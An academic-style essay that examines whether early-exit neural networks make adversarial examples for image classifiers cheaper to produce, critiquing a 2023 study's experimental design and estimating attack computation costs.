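# Early-exit networks as a cheaper source of adversarial examples

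## Early-exit networks and adversarial examples

An early-exit network is a neural network that has classifiers at several depths and stops at the first one that is confident enough in its answer. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Attackers usually make one by running a network forwards and backwards, often many times, and changing the image slightly after each run. Each run might be shorter on a network that can stop part-way through. In *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, Haque and Yang (2023) concluded that adversarial examples take less computation to produce on such networks than on ordinary ones.

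### The exit rule

An ordinary image classifier passes every image through the same stack of layers. The last layer produces a score for each class, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. A clear photograph of a dog costs exactly as much computation as a blurred one of a dog half hidden behind a sofa. Han, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Neural Networks*, call models of this kind static and write them as a chain of $L$ layers:

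$$y = F^L \circ \cdots \circ F^1(x)$$

Early exiting replaces the fixed $L$ with a depth that depends on the image $x$. To get this behaviour, a designer cuts the stack into blocks and puts a small classifier, called an exit, after each block. The ordinary output layer becomes the final exit. Write $C_i(x)$ for the confidence of exit $i$ in its own prediction and $\tau_i$ for the exit threshold. The network goes through the exits in order and answers at the first one where

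$$C_i(x) \ge \tau_i$$

Confidence usually means the highest softmax probability. *ExitLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and Constantinides, 2026) also lists two alternatives: the margin between the leading classes and the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are.

Suppose a network has four exits, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its full computation, with a threshold of 0.9 at each of the first three. The numbers in this example are invented, but the two test images come from *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017). One shows a horse in a standard pose, and the other shows a horse from an odd viewpoint. The image of the standard pose goes through the first block, and exit 1 gives "horse" a probability of 0.96. This is above the threshold, so the network outputs "horse" without running the other three blocks.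 The exit depth, the share of the full computation done before the image exits, is 25%.

Exit 1 outputs "dog" at 0.45 for the odd horse, which is too low to stop, so the second block runs, starting from what the first block has already computed. Exit 2 outputs "horse" at 0.58 and exit 3 outputs "horse" at 0.81. Both are still too low, so the fourth block runs. The final exit outputs "horse" at 0.88 and has no threshold to meet, because no layers remain after it. This image required running the whole network plus three small classifiers, which is slightly more computation than a static network would have used.

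When no exit is confident enough, some designs use the final exit's answer, as in the example. Others use the most confident prediction from any exit, so an image that scores 0.89 at exit 3 and 0.85 at the final exit gets the answer from exit 3.

Raising the thresholds sends more images deeper into the network, which takes more computation and usually improves accuracy. Huang and colleagues set their thresholds on held-out images to keep average computation within a given limit. A threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee that 90% of answers are right. *SQUAD* (2026) describes confidence thresholds as often unreliable because networks are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence scores do not match how often they are correct.

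### Where the design came from

Most work on early exits builds on three designs. One of them, *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017), dates from 2016 and added side branches to three well-known image classifiers: LeNet, AlexNet and the 110-layer version of ResNet. It measures confidence by entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability, so an image leaves when the entropy falls below the threshold. On handwritten digits, 94% of test images left LeNet at its one early exit. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 66% left AlexNet at the first exit. With ResNet, only 41% left at the first exit and 45% went through the whole network. Early exits still cut ResNet's average running time nearly in half, while accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

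Huang and colleagues designed Multi-Scale Dense Networks (ICLR 2018) to address problems with attaching exits to existing networks. When they added a single early exit to a ResNet and trained the whole network, the final exit lost up to 7% of its accuracy. They suspected that the layers before the early exit were adapting to it and discarding information that later layers needed. Early layers also work on fine detail and lack the coarse, whole-image features that a classifier needs. Their design therefore keeps fine and coarse features side by side at every depth, and connects each layer to all the later ones so that later layers can still use information that the layers in between discard.

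*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) went back to off-the-shelf networks, and Haque and Yang used its method. The method keeps the final exit of a network such as VGG-16, ResNet-56 or MobileNet and adds six early ones, after the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. Each early exit consists of a pooling step, which shrinks the layer's output, and a single fully connected layer that makes the prediction, so the extra computation is minor. The method is one of those that fall back on the most confident prediction. Other placements work too. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave a 38-layer ResNet six early exits, two in each of its three groups of blocks, and the exits added less than 2% to its computation.

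The new exits then need training, and the training method affects any later comparison with a static network. One option is to freeze the original weights and train only the exits, so that the final exit gives the same predictions and gradients as the static network. The other is to train everything together, which makes the early exits much more accurate. On CIFAR-10, with computation limited to a quarter of the full amount, Kaya and colleagues got 76.2% accuracy from a jointly trained ResNet-56 and 57.6% from one with frozen weights. But joint training also changes the original weights, so if the network turns out easier or harder to attack than the static one, the cause could be the changed weights rather than the exits.

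In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) describe joint training as the most common choice, but argue for a mixed approach that trains the original network first and then trains the network and its exits together. With a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the mixed approach reached 75.9% accuracy at full budget, against 74.2% for joint training and 73.8% for frozen weights. At a quarter of the budget, it was about as accurate as joint training.

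The same networks are still in use. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) experimented on VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet, and noted that early exits have also spread to transformers and large language models. Image classification remains the most studied case, and nearly all the evidence on adversarial examples comes from it.

### Adversarial examples and three ways to make them

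Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer, often with high confidence. To make "small" precise, researchers set a bound $\epsilon$ on the change. The commonest bound applies to every pixel value separately:

$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

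On CIFAR-10, a typical limit is 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to suggest why such small changes are enough. The model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by $\epsilon m n$. Each input changes by only $\epsilon$, but an image has thousands of inputs, so the small shifts add up. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

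To attack a deep network, the attacker uses the network's loss $J(x, y)$, a number that is large when the prediction for image $x$ is far from the true label $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The input gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

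The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, does this once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. This is crude but can be very effective. With a large bound of 0.25 on handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

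Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the bound whenever a step takes it outside. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as repeated FGSM with clipping and a random starting point near the original image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all very similar. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, a conjecture that has good experimental support but has not been proved.

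The momentum method (MI-FGSM) of Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keeps a running sum $g$ of past gradients and steps in the direction of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor $\mu$ sets the weight of older gradients, and $\mu = 0$ gives plain repeated FGSM. Including older gradients steadies the update direction and helps the image escape from poor local maxima, where every small step lowers the loss although a higher loss exists further away.

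A static network has one output and therefore one loss for an attacker to maximize, but an early-exit network has a loss at every exit, so the attacker has to choose among them. Choosing the loss at an early exit could reduce the computation needed for each gradient step.

### Whose gradients, and what counts as success

All three methods need gradients, which an attacker can compute only on a network whose weights are available. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the weights of the target, the network that the examples are meant to fool. In the surrogate setting, the attacker lacks those weights, so they compute the examples on another network, the surrogate, and then try them on the target. Haque and Yang obtained their surrogates by feeding images to the target and training a second network on the labels it returned. Surrogate attacks rely on transfer, the tendency of an example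 made on one network to fool another. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks learning similar boundaries between classes around a given image.

Transfer is far from automatic, and a stronger attack on the surrogate is not always a stronger attack on the target. Dong and colleagues made examples on Inception v3, a static network, using photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and tried them on that network and on three others. These are the percentages of examples that succeeded:

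| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Repeated FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Repeated FGSM never failed on the network it was computed on, but it transferred worse than a single step did. Dong and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which many greedy steps fit the image to quirks of the surrogate that other networks do not share. The figures date from 2017, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current attacks transfer. They still show why an attack that takes little compute on a surrogate must be tested separately on the target.

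The table reports attack success rates, meaning the share of generated examples that the target misclassifies. The rate depends on which images the attacker starts from. If a target already misclassifies 30% of clean images, an attack that changes nothing has a 30% success rate on the full set. Starting only from images that the target classifies correctly avoids counting these existing errors as successes.

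Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the target still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. It can be calculated from the attack success rate if the clean accuracy is known, along with which images the success rate covers. For example, a network with 90% clean accuracy, facing an attack that succeeds on half of the correctly classified images, has a robust accuracy of 45%. For an early-exit target, the attack should be judged by the prediction at the exit where the altered image leaves the network, which may not be the exit that the attacker used.

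The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against its own current weights. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ to each image, in practice using PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images. On CIFAR-10 in 2017, a network trained against seven-step PGD reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step white-box attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. Seven-step examples from a separately trained copy were much weaker, leaving accuracy at 64.2%, and those from a copy without adversarial training barely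 lowered it, to 86.0%. The defence takes a lot of computation because it runs seven attack steps on each image before each weight update. Hu and colleagues extended it to early-exit networks by summing the losses of all the exits on both clean and altered images.

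## The claim that early exits make attacks cheaper, and the 2023 experiment behind it

Haque and Yang presented their paper at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision. They drew two findings about attacks from the paper's first experiment. Finding 1 is that adversarial examples transfer better from early-exit networks to static ones than from static networks to early-exit ones. Finding 2 is that early-exit surrogates are a "more efficient and more effective way to generate adversarial examples" than static surrogates. In the introduction, Haque and Yang explain the efficiency gain in terms of time. They say an attacker with an early-exit surrogate can make more adversarial examples in the same time, and that these often fool static networks too.

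Efficiency and effectiveness are different advantages, and a surrogate can have one without the other. Let $p$ be the attack success rate on the target and $c$ the computation spent on each example, with subscripts $E$ for an early-exit surrogate and $S$ for a static one. The early-exit surrogate produces more successful examples per unit of computation when

$$\frac{p_E}{c_E} > \frac{p_S}{c_S}$$

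If an early exit halves the computation, the early-exit surrogate does better on this measure as long as its success rate is more than half the static surrogate's. Finding 2 is stronger, because it says the early-exit surrogate both uses less computation ($c_E < c_S$) and succeeds more often ($p_E > p_S$).

### The argument in four premises

Haque and Yang get from their measurements to this claim in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

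1. An attack step costs less when the network stops early.
2. Inputs under attack do stop early.
3. The resulting examples work beyond the exit where the attacker found them, at other exits and on other networks.
4. Nothing equally cheap is available on static networks.

The first two premises together determine the cost. If an attack takes $T$ steps and uses exit $e_t$ at step $t$, its cost in full runs of the network is

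$$c_E = \sum_{t=1}^{T} k(e_t)$$

where $k(e)$ is the cost of running forwards to exit $e$ and back again, as a share of a full run. The same attack on a static network costs $T$. The saving disappears if most steps go deep, or if gradients from early exits are so poor that the attacker needs many more steps.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Anyone can cut VGG-16 off after its sixth layer, a little under halfway through its computation, add a classifier there and train the result as an ordinary static network. A step on this small network takes about as much computation as a step that stops at an exit in the same place. If the small network's examples fool the target just as often, the saving comes from using a small network, not from early exits.

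Haque and Yang assumed the first premise and collected evidence on the second and third, but did not test the fourth. They later measured how attacks shift the exit depth and which exit's label changes first, and designed an attack called Early Attack. Findings 1 and 2 do not depend on this later work.

### How the experiment worked

Haque and Yang worked in the surrogate setting, where the attacker lacks the target's weights. They pointed out that such an attacker would normally assume the target is static, and they wanted to know what happens when the surrogate and the target differ in type. They used VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a static version of each architecture and an early-exit version built by the method of Kaya and colleagues.

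To train a surrogate, the researchers sent the target 5,000 images, half of the held-out validation set, and recorded the labels it returned. Because 5,000 images were too few for training, they added copies corrupted with either Gaussian noise or altered brightness, at five intensities each. Each type of corruption added 25,000 images, for a total of 55,000.

A static target always got an early-exit surrogate, and an early-exit target always got a static one. There were three pairs, each of which Haque and Yang also ran in reverse:

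| Static surrogate → early-exit target | Early-exit surrogate → static target |
|---|---|
| ResNet-56 → VGG-16 | VGG-16 → ResNet-56 |
| MobileNet → MobileNet | MobileNet → MobileNet |
| MobileNet → ResNet-56 | ResNet-56 → MobileNet |

Two of the surrogate-target pairs mix architectures because a real attacker would be unlikely to guess the target's architecture. Haque and Yang used FGSM and PGD to generate adversarial examples on each surrogate, then measured their attack success rate on the target.

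### Transfer rates, exit numbers and image quality

On average, examples from early-exit surrogates fooled static targets more often than examples from static surrogates fooled early-exit targets. Haque and Yang show the success rates only in charts, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely. They suggest lower variance in early-exit networks as one reason for it. Against early-exit targets, FGSM did better than PGD. Early-exit surrogates also did better with the momentum method, MI-FGSM, and on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide instead of 32, although transfer fell slightly in both directions on the larger images. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one attack or one image size.

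Success rates were also higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Part of this difference may come from images that the target misclassified even without an attack. Haque and Yang do not mention excluding such images, and networks make many more mistakes on CIFAR-100. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained static ResNet-18 networks that correctly classified 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 73% of clean CIFAR-100 images. The same problem could affect the comparison between directions. Kaya and colleagues found that joint training can improve accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the last early exit of a jointly trained VGG-16 reached 63.1%, against 58.6% for the static network. If Haque and Yang's early-exit targets were similarly more accurate than their static targets, the static targets would have made more errors before the attack, and these could have been counted as successful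 attacks.

To assess how much computation the attacks needed, Haque and Yang plotted which exit produced each adversarial example. With PGD, more than 70% of the examples came from the first three exits. The FGSM results were less favourable, with more than half of the examples coming from later exits in three cases (VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and MobileNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100).

They also compared image quality using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how close an altered image is to the original, with higher values meaning closer. The average was 23.19 dB for examples made on early-exit networks and 23.20 dB for those made on static ones. Similar averages are expected because FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ whichever network supplies the gradient. They confirm that neither set of examples was more effective because of larger changes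 to the images.

The PSNR also gives an idea of how large the changes were. By the usual definition,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

where $r$ is the root-mean-square change in the pixel values. A PSNR of 23.2 corresponds to $r \approx 17.6$. Since $r$ cannot exceed the bound, $\epsilon$ must have been at least about 18/255, more than twice the typical limit of 8/255, which would keep the PSNR above 30. Ravikumar and colleagues found that transfer rises steadily with attack strength. Success rates from the 2023 experiment are therefore not comparable with rates measured at 8/255, though a large bound does not by itself favour one direction over the other.

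### Exit number as a stand-in for cost

Haque and Yang report no running times or operation counts, so the case for efficiency rests on exit numbers. Kaya and colleagues' method gives a rough estimate of the computation needed to reach each exit, putting the first three at about 15%, 30% and 45% of the total. Haque and Yang do not list their own placements, but they mention that VGG-16's first exit comes after its second layer. That placement fits the method, because on images of this size the first two layers do about 13% of VGG-16's multiplications and the first three about 19%, so the second layer is the closest to 15%.

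Suppose that the other exits follow the same scheme. If 70% of the PGD examples needed at most 45% of a run and the rest needed a full one, the average would be at most

$$0.7 \times 0.45 + 0.3 \times 1 \approx 0.62$$

of a full run. A saving of at least 38% would be well worth having. But PGD runs the network many times for each example, and the plots show one exit number per example. Haque and Yang do not explain which run that number describes, or whether the network chose an exit afresh at each step.

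The estimated saving can depend heavily on which steps' exits are recorded. In a hypothetical ten-step attack, the image leaves at the 15% exit for the first four steps. By then the changes have reduced the network's confidence, so the image leaves at the 75% exit for the remaining six. The attack uses as much computation as $4 \times 0.15 + 6 \times 0.75 = 5.1$ full runs instead of ten, a saving of 49%. Recording only the first or last exit would give an estimate of 85% or 25%, respectively.

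The plots suggest that at least some of the exit numbers do not come from the start of the attack. FGSM computes its only gradient, and PGD its first, on nearly the same image, so if the exit numbers came from that first run, the two attacks should show similar distributions on the same network. Instead, PGD examples came mostly from the first three exits, while on some of the networks most FGSM examples came from later ones. This difference could arise because the plots include only successful examples and the two attacks succeeded on different images. But the numbers may well describe where the finished example left the network, in which case they measure the computation needed to classify an adversarial example rather than to make one.

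Training the surrogate also takes computation. Kaya and colleagues trained their networks for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, which would mean 5.5 million runs for a surrogate trained on 55,000 images. Adding exits and training everything jointly took them about 10% longer, equivalent here to another 550,000 runs. Going by their timings for VGG-16, adding exits to a trained, frozen network takes a similar amount of extra computation. An attacker who then makes 5,000 examples with 40 steps of PGD each uses 200,000 runs, so early exits that halved this would save 100,000. At that rate, the attacker would have to make about 27,500 examples before the savings made up for training the exits. These figures are rough, and they do not apply to an attacker who already has the weights of an early-exit network, but they suggest that a claim of "more examples in the same time" needs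 to specify whether that time includes training.

An attacker who always uses the first three exits could avoid most of this by not training the later layers. But that surrogate would be a small network without the rest of VGG-16, which again raises the question of whether a static network could need as little compute.

### What reversing a pair leaves open

Haque and Yang did not attack the same target with both early-exit and static surrogates, which is the test needed to tell whether early-exit surrogates are more effective. They compared attacks from early-exit surrogates on static targets with attacks from static surrogates on early-exit targets. Because both the surrogate and the target change type, the higher success rate could come from better surrogates or from easier targets.

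The following success rates are invented, but they show how Finding 1 could be true and the effectiveness half of Finding 2 false:

| | Static target | Early-exit target |
|---|---|---|
| Static surrogate | 60% | 40% |
| Early-exit surrogate | 55% | 35% |

The 2023 experiment measured only the 55% transfer from early-exit to static networks and the 40% transfer in the other direction. The first is higher, as in Finding 1, but the static surrogate does better against either target. The whole gap arises because the early-exit target is harder to fool. Haque and Yang conclude that early-exit networks are more robust than static ones. If they are right, that robustness alone could explain the gap, even if early-exit surrogates have no advantage.

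Architecture is another problem, at least for two of the three pairs. In one pair, examples made on early-exit VGG-16 are used against static ResNet-56 and then the roles reverse, so the surrogate is a VGG in one direction and a ResNet in the other. Ravikumar and colleagues tested such reversals using only static networks, on images that both networks classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, examples made on VGG networks transferred better to ResNets than the other way round, averaged over five training runs of each network. They concluded that VGG networks make good surrogates and that ResNets are easy targets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also identified VGG-16 and VGG-19 as the best surrogates among 18 static classifiers. So for VGG-16 and ResNet-56, the direction that Haque and Yang found to be stronger might well have been stronger without early exits.

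Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) report the opposite pattern in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They ran repeated FGSM on ImageNet classifiers and found that examples made on ResNet-18 fooled a 13-layer VGG 58.0% of the time, while examples made on the VGG fooled ResNet-18 only 26.8% of the time. Their VGG networks used batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers, but so did some of those that Ravikumar and colleagues tested. The datasets also differed, and CIFAR is the closer match to the 2023 experiment. Because the studies disagree, there is no known "VGG effect" to subtract from Haque and Yang's result, and Haque and Yang would have needed to run the static pairs themselves to measure it.

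The MobileNet pair is the most informative of the three because both networks have the same architecture. Haque and Yang discuss the average over all the pairs but do not discuss this one separately. Even for this pair, a gap could reflect a more robust early-exit target.

Training details can also produce an asymmetry. Ravikumar and colleagues trained the same static network, VGG-11, with two optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, 77.5% of the examples made on SGD-trained networks transferred to Adam-trained ones, against 64.5% in the other direction. Kaya and colleagues used Adam to train exits on frozen networks, so a careless comparison could easily confuse the effect of the optimizer with that of the network type. *Going Further* (2023) reports that examples transfer best from surrogates whose training stops soon after a reduction in the learning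 rate, and less well from fully trained ones. Haque and Yang describe only the images and labels they used to train both kinds of surrogate.

Random starting weights are a smaller worry. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that two surrogates differing only in their initial weights agreed about 80% of the time on whether an example would transfer. Much of the disagreement over individual images cancels out in an average. Ravikumar and colleagues found a transfer rate of 89.9% with ten differently initialized ResNet-18 networks, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. Initialization alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between early-exit and static surrogates, though it might explain a gap of two or three points.

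### Later work and a controlled version

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment, though research on early-exit networks has continued on related questions. *NEO-KD* (2023) trains a network to reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between its exits. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* that attacking a fixed set of exits can make a defence look stronger than it is. Haque and Yang's group moved towards attacks that make a network use more computation, which Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues survey in *SoK*. None of this work compares early-exit and static surrogates against the same targets.

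A controlled version would be fairly cheap by current standards, since all the networks are small. It would need five surrogates for each architecture:

| Surrogate | Where the gradient comes from | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Static network | Its only output | Baseline |
| The same network with frozen weights and added exits | An early exit | Tests early gradients without changing the original weights |
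| Jointly trained early-exit network | The final exit | Tests the effect of joint training |
| Jointly trained early-exit network | The exit where the image stops, chosen again at each step | Tests the claim itself |
| Small static network as costly as an early exit | Its only output | Tests whether static networks can be equally cheap |

Every surrogate would attack the same targets, including static and early-exit versions of each architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a similar design to study adversarial training. It compares surrogates trained with and without it, both within and between two families of image classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The overall level of transfer varied between combinations, but the adversarially trained surrogates did better in all of them, which is much more convincing than an average over mixed pairs.

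Three pairs of networks are also too few. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors for each attack and concludes that transfer depends on the combination of surrogate, attack and target. The targets should include vision transformers. In a benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), examples made on four convolutional networks at once fooled those four at least 99% of the time, but fooled a standard vision transformer only 32% of the time.

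The small static networks should come in several sizes, because the best depth is hard to guess. Wu and colleagues found that smaller networks make better surrogates, with some exceptions. In tests on commercial image-recognition services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that VGG-16 was a better surrogate than the smaller VGG-11 and VGG-13 and the larger VGG-19. Comparing an early-exit network with only one small network might therefore unfairly favor either one.

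All success rates should cover images that every network classifies correctly, with the number of images attacked as the denominator. Ravikumar and colleagues instead divide the number of examples that transfer by the number that fool the surrogate. That is a sensible measure of transfer, but a poor measure of how many working examples an attacker gets from a given amount of computation. With Adam-trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the surrogate on about 3,300 images on average, and about half of those examples transferred. But the attack started from more than 8,000 images, so only about a fifth of them yielded examples that fooled the target.

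Finally, the attacks should be compared using equal amounts of computation. Wu and colleagues did this for static networks by allowing 100 gradient calculations per image. Repeated FGSM took 100 steps with one gradient each, while their own method took five steps, each using the average of 20 gradients computed at slightly noisy copies of the image. When attacks made on a DenseNet were transferred to a ResNet-34, the success rate was 59.9% with repeated FGSM and 87.2% with their method. For early-exit networks, the comparison would have to count operations instead of gradients, since a gradient from the first exit takes much less computation than one from the last. The count should cover every step of the attack, and the computation used to train the surrogate should be reported separately.

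With those numbers, the most important comparison is between the last two rows of the surrogate table. If the early-exit network fools more targets than the best small static network on the same compute budget, then early exits do make attacks take less compute. If the small network does as well or better, an attacker has no reason to use early exits unless they already have an early-exit network.

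## What one attack step costs when the network stops early

Haque and Yang took for granted the first premise, that an attack step uses fewer computing resources when the network stops early. The premise holds for the number of operations, which falls by about the same proportion as the depth. Saving time is harder because graphics processors (GPUs) work on many images at once, and those images leave at different exits.

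### Why an attack needs only half of the backward pass

A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that attacks with 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as classifying the image once. That is equivalent to two forward passes per step, with the backward pass counted as one forward pass.

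Training is more expensive. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used in machine learning, a full backward pass usually takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. The reason is visible in a single layer that multiplies its input $a$ by its weights $W$ to get an output $s = aW$. The forward pass needs one matrix multiplication. The backward pass starts from the gradient at the layer's output and needs two:

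$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\, W^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = a^\top\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}$$

The first product gives the gradient for the layer below. The second is the weight gradient, which training uses to update the weights. Each takes about as many operations as the forward multiplication, so a training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

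An attacker keeps the weights fixed, so the second product is unnecessary. Nothing else in the backward pass depends on it, so skipping it leaves the input gradient and the adversarial example unchanged. *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (Bu, 2022) named this shortcut semi-backward propagation. In theory, it reduces the compute for a step from the equivalent of three forward passes to two, making the attack 1.5 times as fast.

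Bu timed 50-step PGD on a ResNet-50 with 16 ImageNet-sized images, using six attack libraries and one Tesla T4 GPU. The speed-ups ranged from 1.36 to 1.48 times. In Torchattacks, for example, the time fell from 6.89 to 4.74 seconds. The speed-up was similar for batches of 4 and 128 images.

The change is one line of code that turns off gradients for all the weights before the forward pass. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* recommends the same setting for freezing parts of a model during fine-tuning. The line has to come before the forward pass because that is when PyTorch records the operations it needs for the backward pass. Some of the libraries already requested only the input gradient after the forward pass, and the line still made them faster.

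The shorter backward pass may not explain the whole gain. Bu also measured a speed-up of 1.27 times for Square Attack, which uses random search and has no backward pass. Less record-keeping in the forward pass could explain this speed-up. However, the attack originally took only 0.14 seconds, so the measurement may not mean much.

Semi-backward propagation works on any network, with or without early exits, so a fair comparison has to use it on both the early-exit network and the static one. Otherwise, a one-third saving that is also available on the static network could be mistaken for an advantage of the early-exit attack.

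### A worked example

Suppose that the attacker takes the loss at exit $e$. The forward pass can stop there, and the backward pass starts there. The layers above $e$ have no effect on this loss, so they need no computation in either direction. Apart from the exit classifiers, the relative cost of a step, $k(e)$, is therefore simply the exit depth $d(e)$. If a full forward pass takes $F$ operations, an attack that uses exit $e_t$ at step $t$ costs

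$$2F \sum_{t=1}^{T} d(e_t)$$

An example network uses 80 million operations in a forward pass, close to the 79.42 million multiplications that Hu and colleagues counted for their 38-layer ResNet. It has exits at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth, and the attacker runs 20 steps of PGD. On a static network of the same size, each step needs 80 million operations for the forward pass and 80 million for the backward pass, so the attack uses $20 \times 160 = 3{,}200$ million operations.

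For the early-exit network, assume that 40% of images use the first exit, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the last. These shares are invented, and for simplicity each image uses the same exit at every step.

| Exit depth | Share of images | Operations per step (millions) | Operations for 20 steps (millions) | Contribution to the average (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 40 | 800 | 320 |
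| 50% | 30% | 80 | 1,600 | 480 |
| 75% | 20% | 120 | 2,400 | 480 |
| 100% | 10% | 160 | 3,200 | 320 |

On average, an image goes through 50% of the network's depth and takes 1,600 million operations, half as many as in the static network. The 10% of images that go through the whole network use as much computation in total as the 40% that leave at the first exit. A small increase in the number of images that go deep therefore adds a lot of computation.

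The attacker may also want to check whether the finished example fools the final exit. This takes one full forward pass and raises the total to 1,680 million operations. The same check on the static network brings its total to 3,280 million, so the saving stays close to half. The check reduces the saving more for FGSM, which has only one step. With the check included, FGSM takes 240 million operations on the static network and 160 million on the early-exit one, a saving of a third.

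The saving also depends on whether the attacker's code stops the forward pass at the chosen exit. Code adapted from joint training may run the whole network forwards and pick an exit afterwards, because joint training needs the loss at every exit. The backward pass would still cover only the layers below the chosen exit. In the example, an average step would then take 80 million operations forwards and 40 million backwards, or 2,400 million over 20 steps, which would halve the saving.

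Something similar happens by design in networks that fall back on the most confident exit when no exit meets its threshold, as in the method of Kaya and colleagues. The network has to run to the end to find the most confident exit. If that is exit 3, the step takes 80 million operations forwards and 60 million backwards, a total of 140 million, compared with 120 million for an image that stopped at exit 3.

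The early classifiers add very little computation. In Hu and colleagues' ResNet, they add at most 2%. The same share of the invented network's computation would be 1.6 million operations, or about 0.5 million for each of its three early classifiers. An image that leaves at exit 3 needs all three classifiers in the forward pass but only the third in the backward pass. Averaged over the four groups of images, the classifiers add about 30 million operations to the 1,600 million. They can require more computation in language models, where some designs reuse the model's whole output layer at the early exit.

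### The exit rule has no useful gradient

An attacker who follows the network's own exit rule computes the loss at the exit where the image stops. The exit number is an integer that small changes to the image usually leave unchanged, so its derivative is zero except where the number jumps, and there it is undefined. The input gradient therefore shows how to raise the loss at the current exit, but not which exit the image will use after the step.

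This can make a step counterproductive. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and exit 1 gives "horse", the correct label, a probability of 0.91. The loss is $-\ln 0.91 \approx 0.094$. A small PGD step lowers the probability to 0.89, which raises the loss at exit 1 to 0.117, as intended. But 0.89 is below the threshold, so the image now continues to exit 2, where "horse" has a probability of 0.97 and the loss is 0.030. The network's final probability for the correct label is now higher than before the step, and the next attack step takes twice as much computation.

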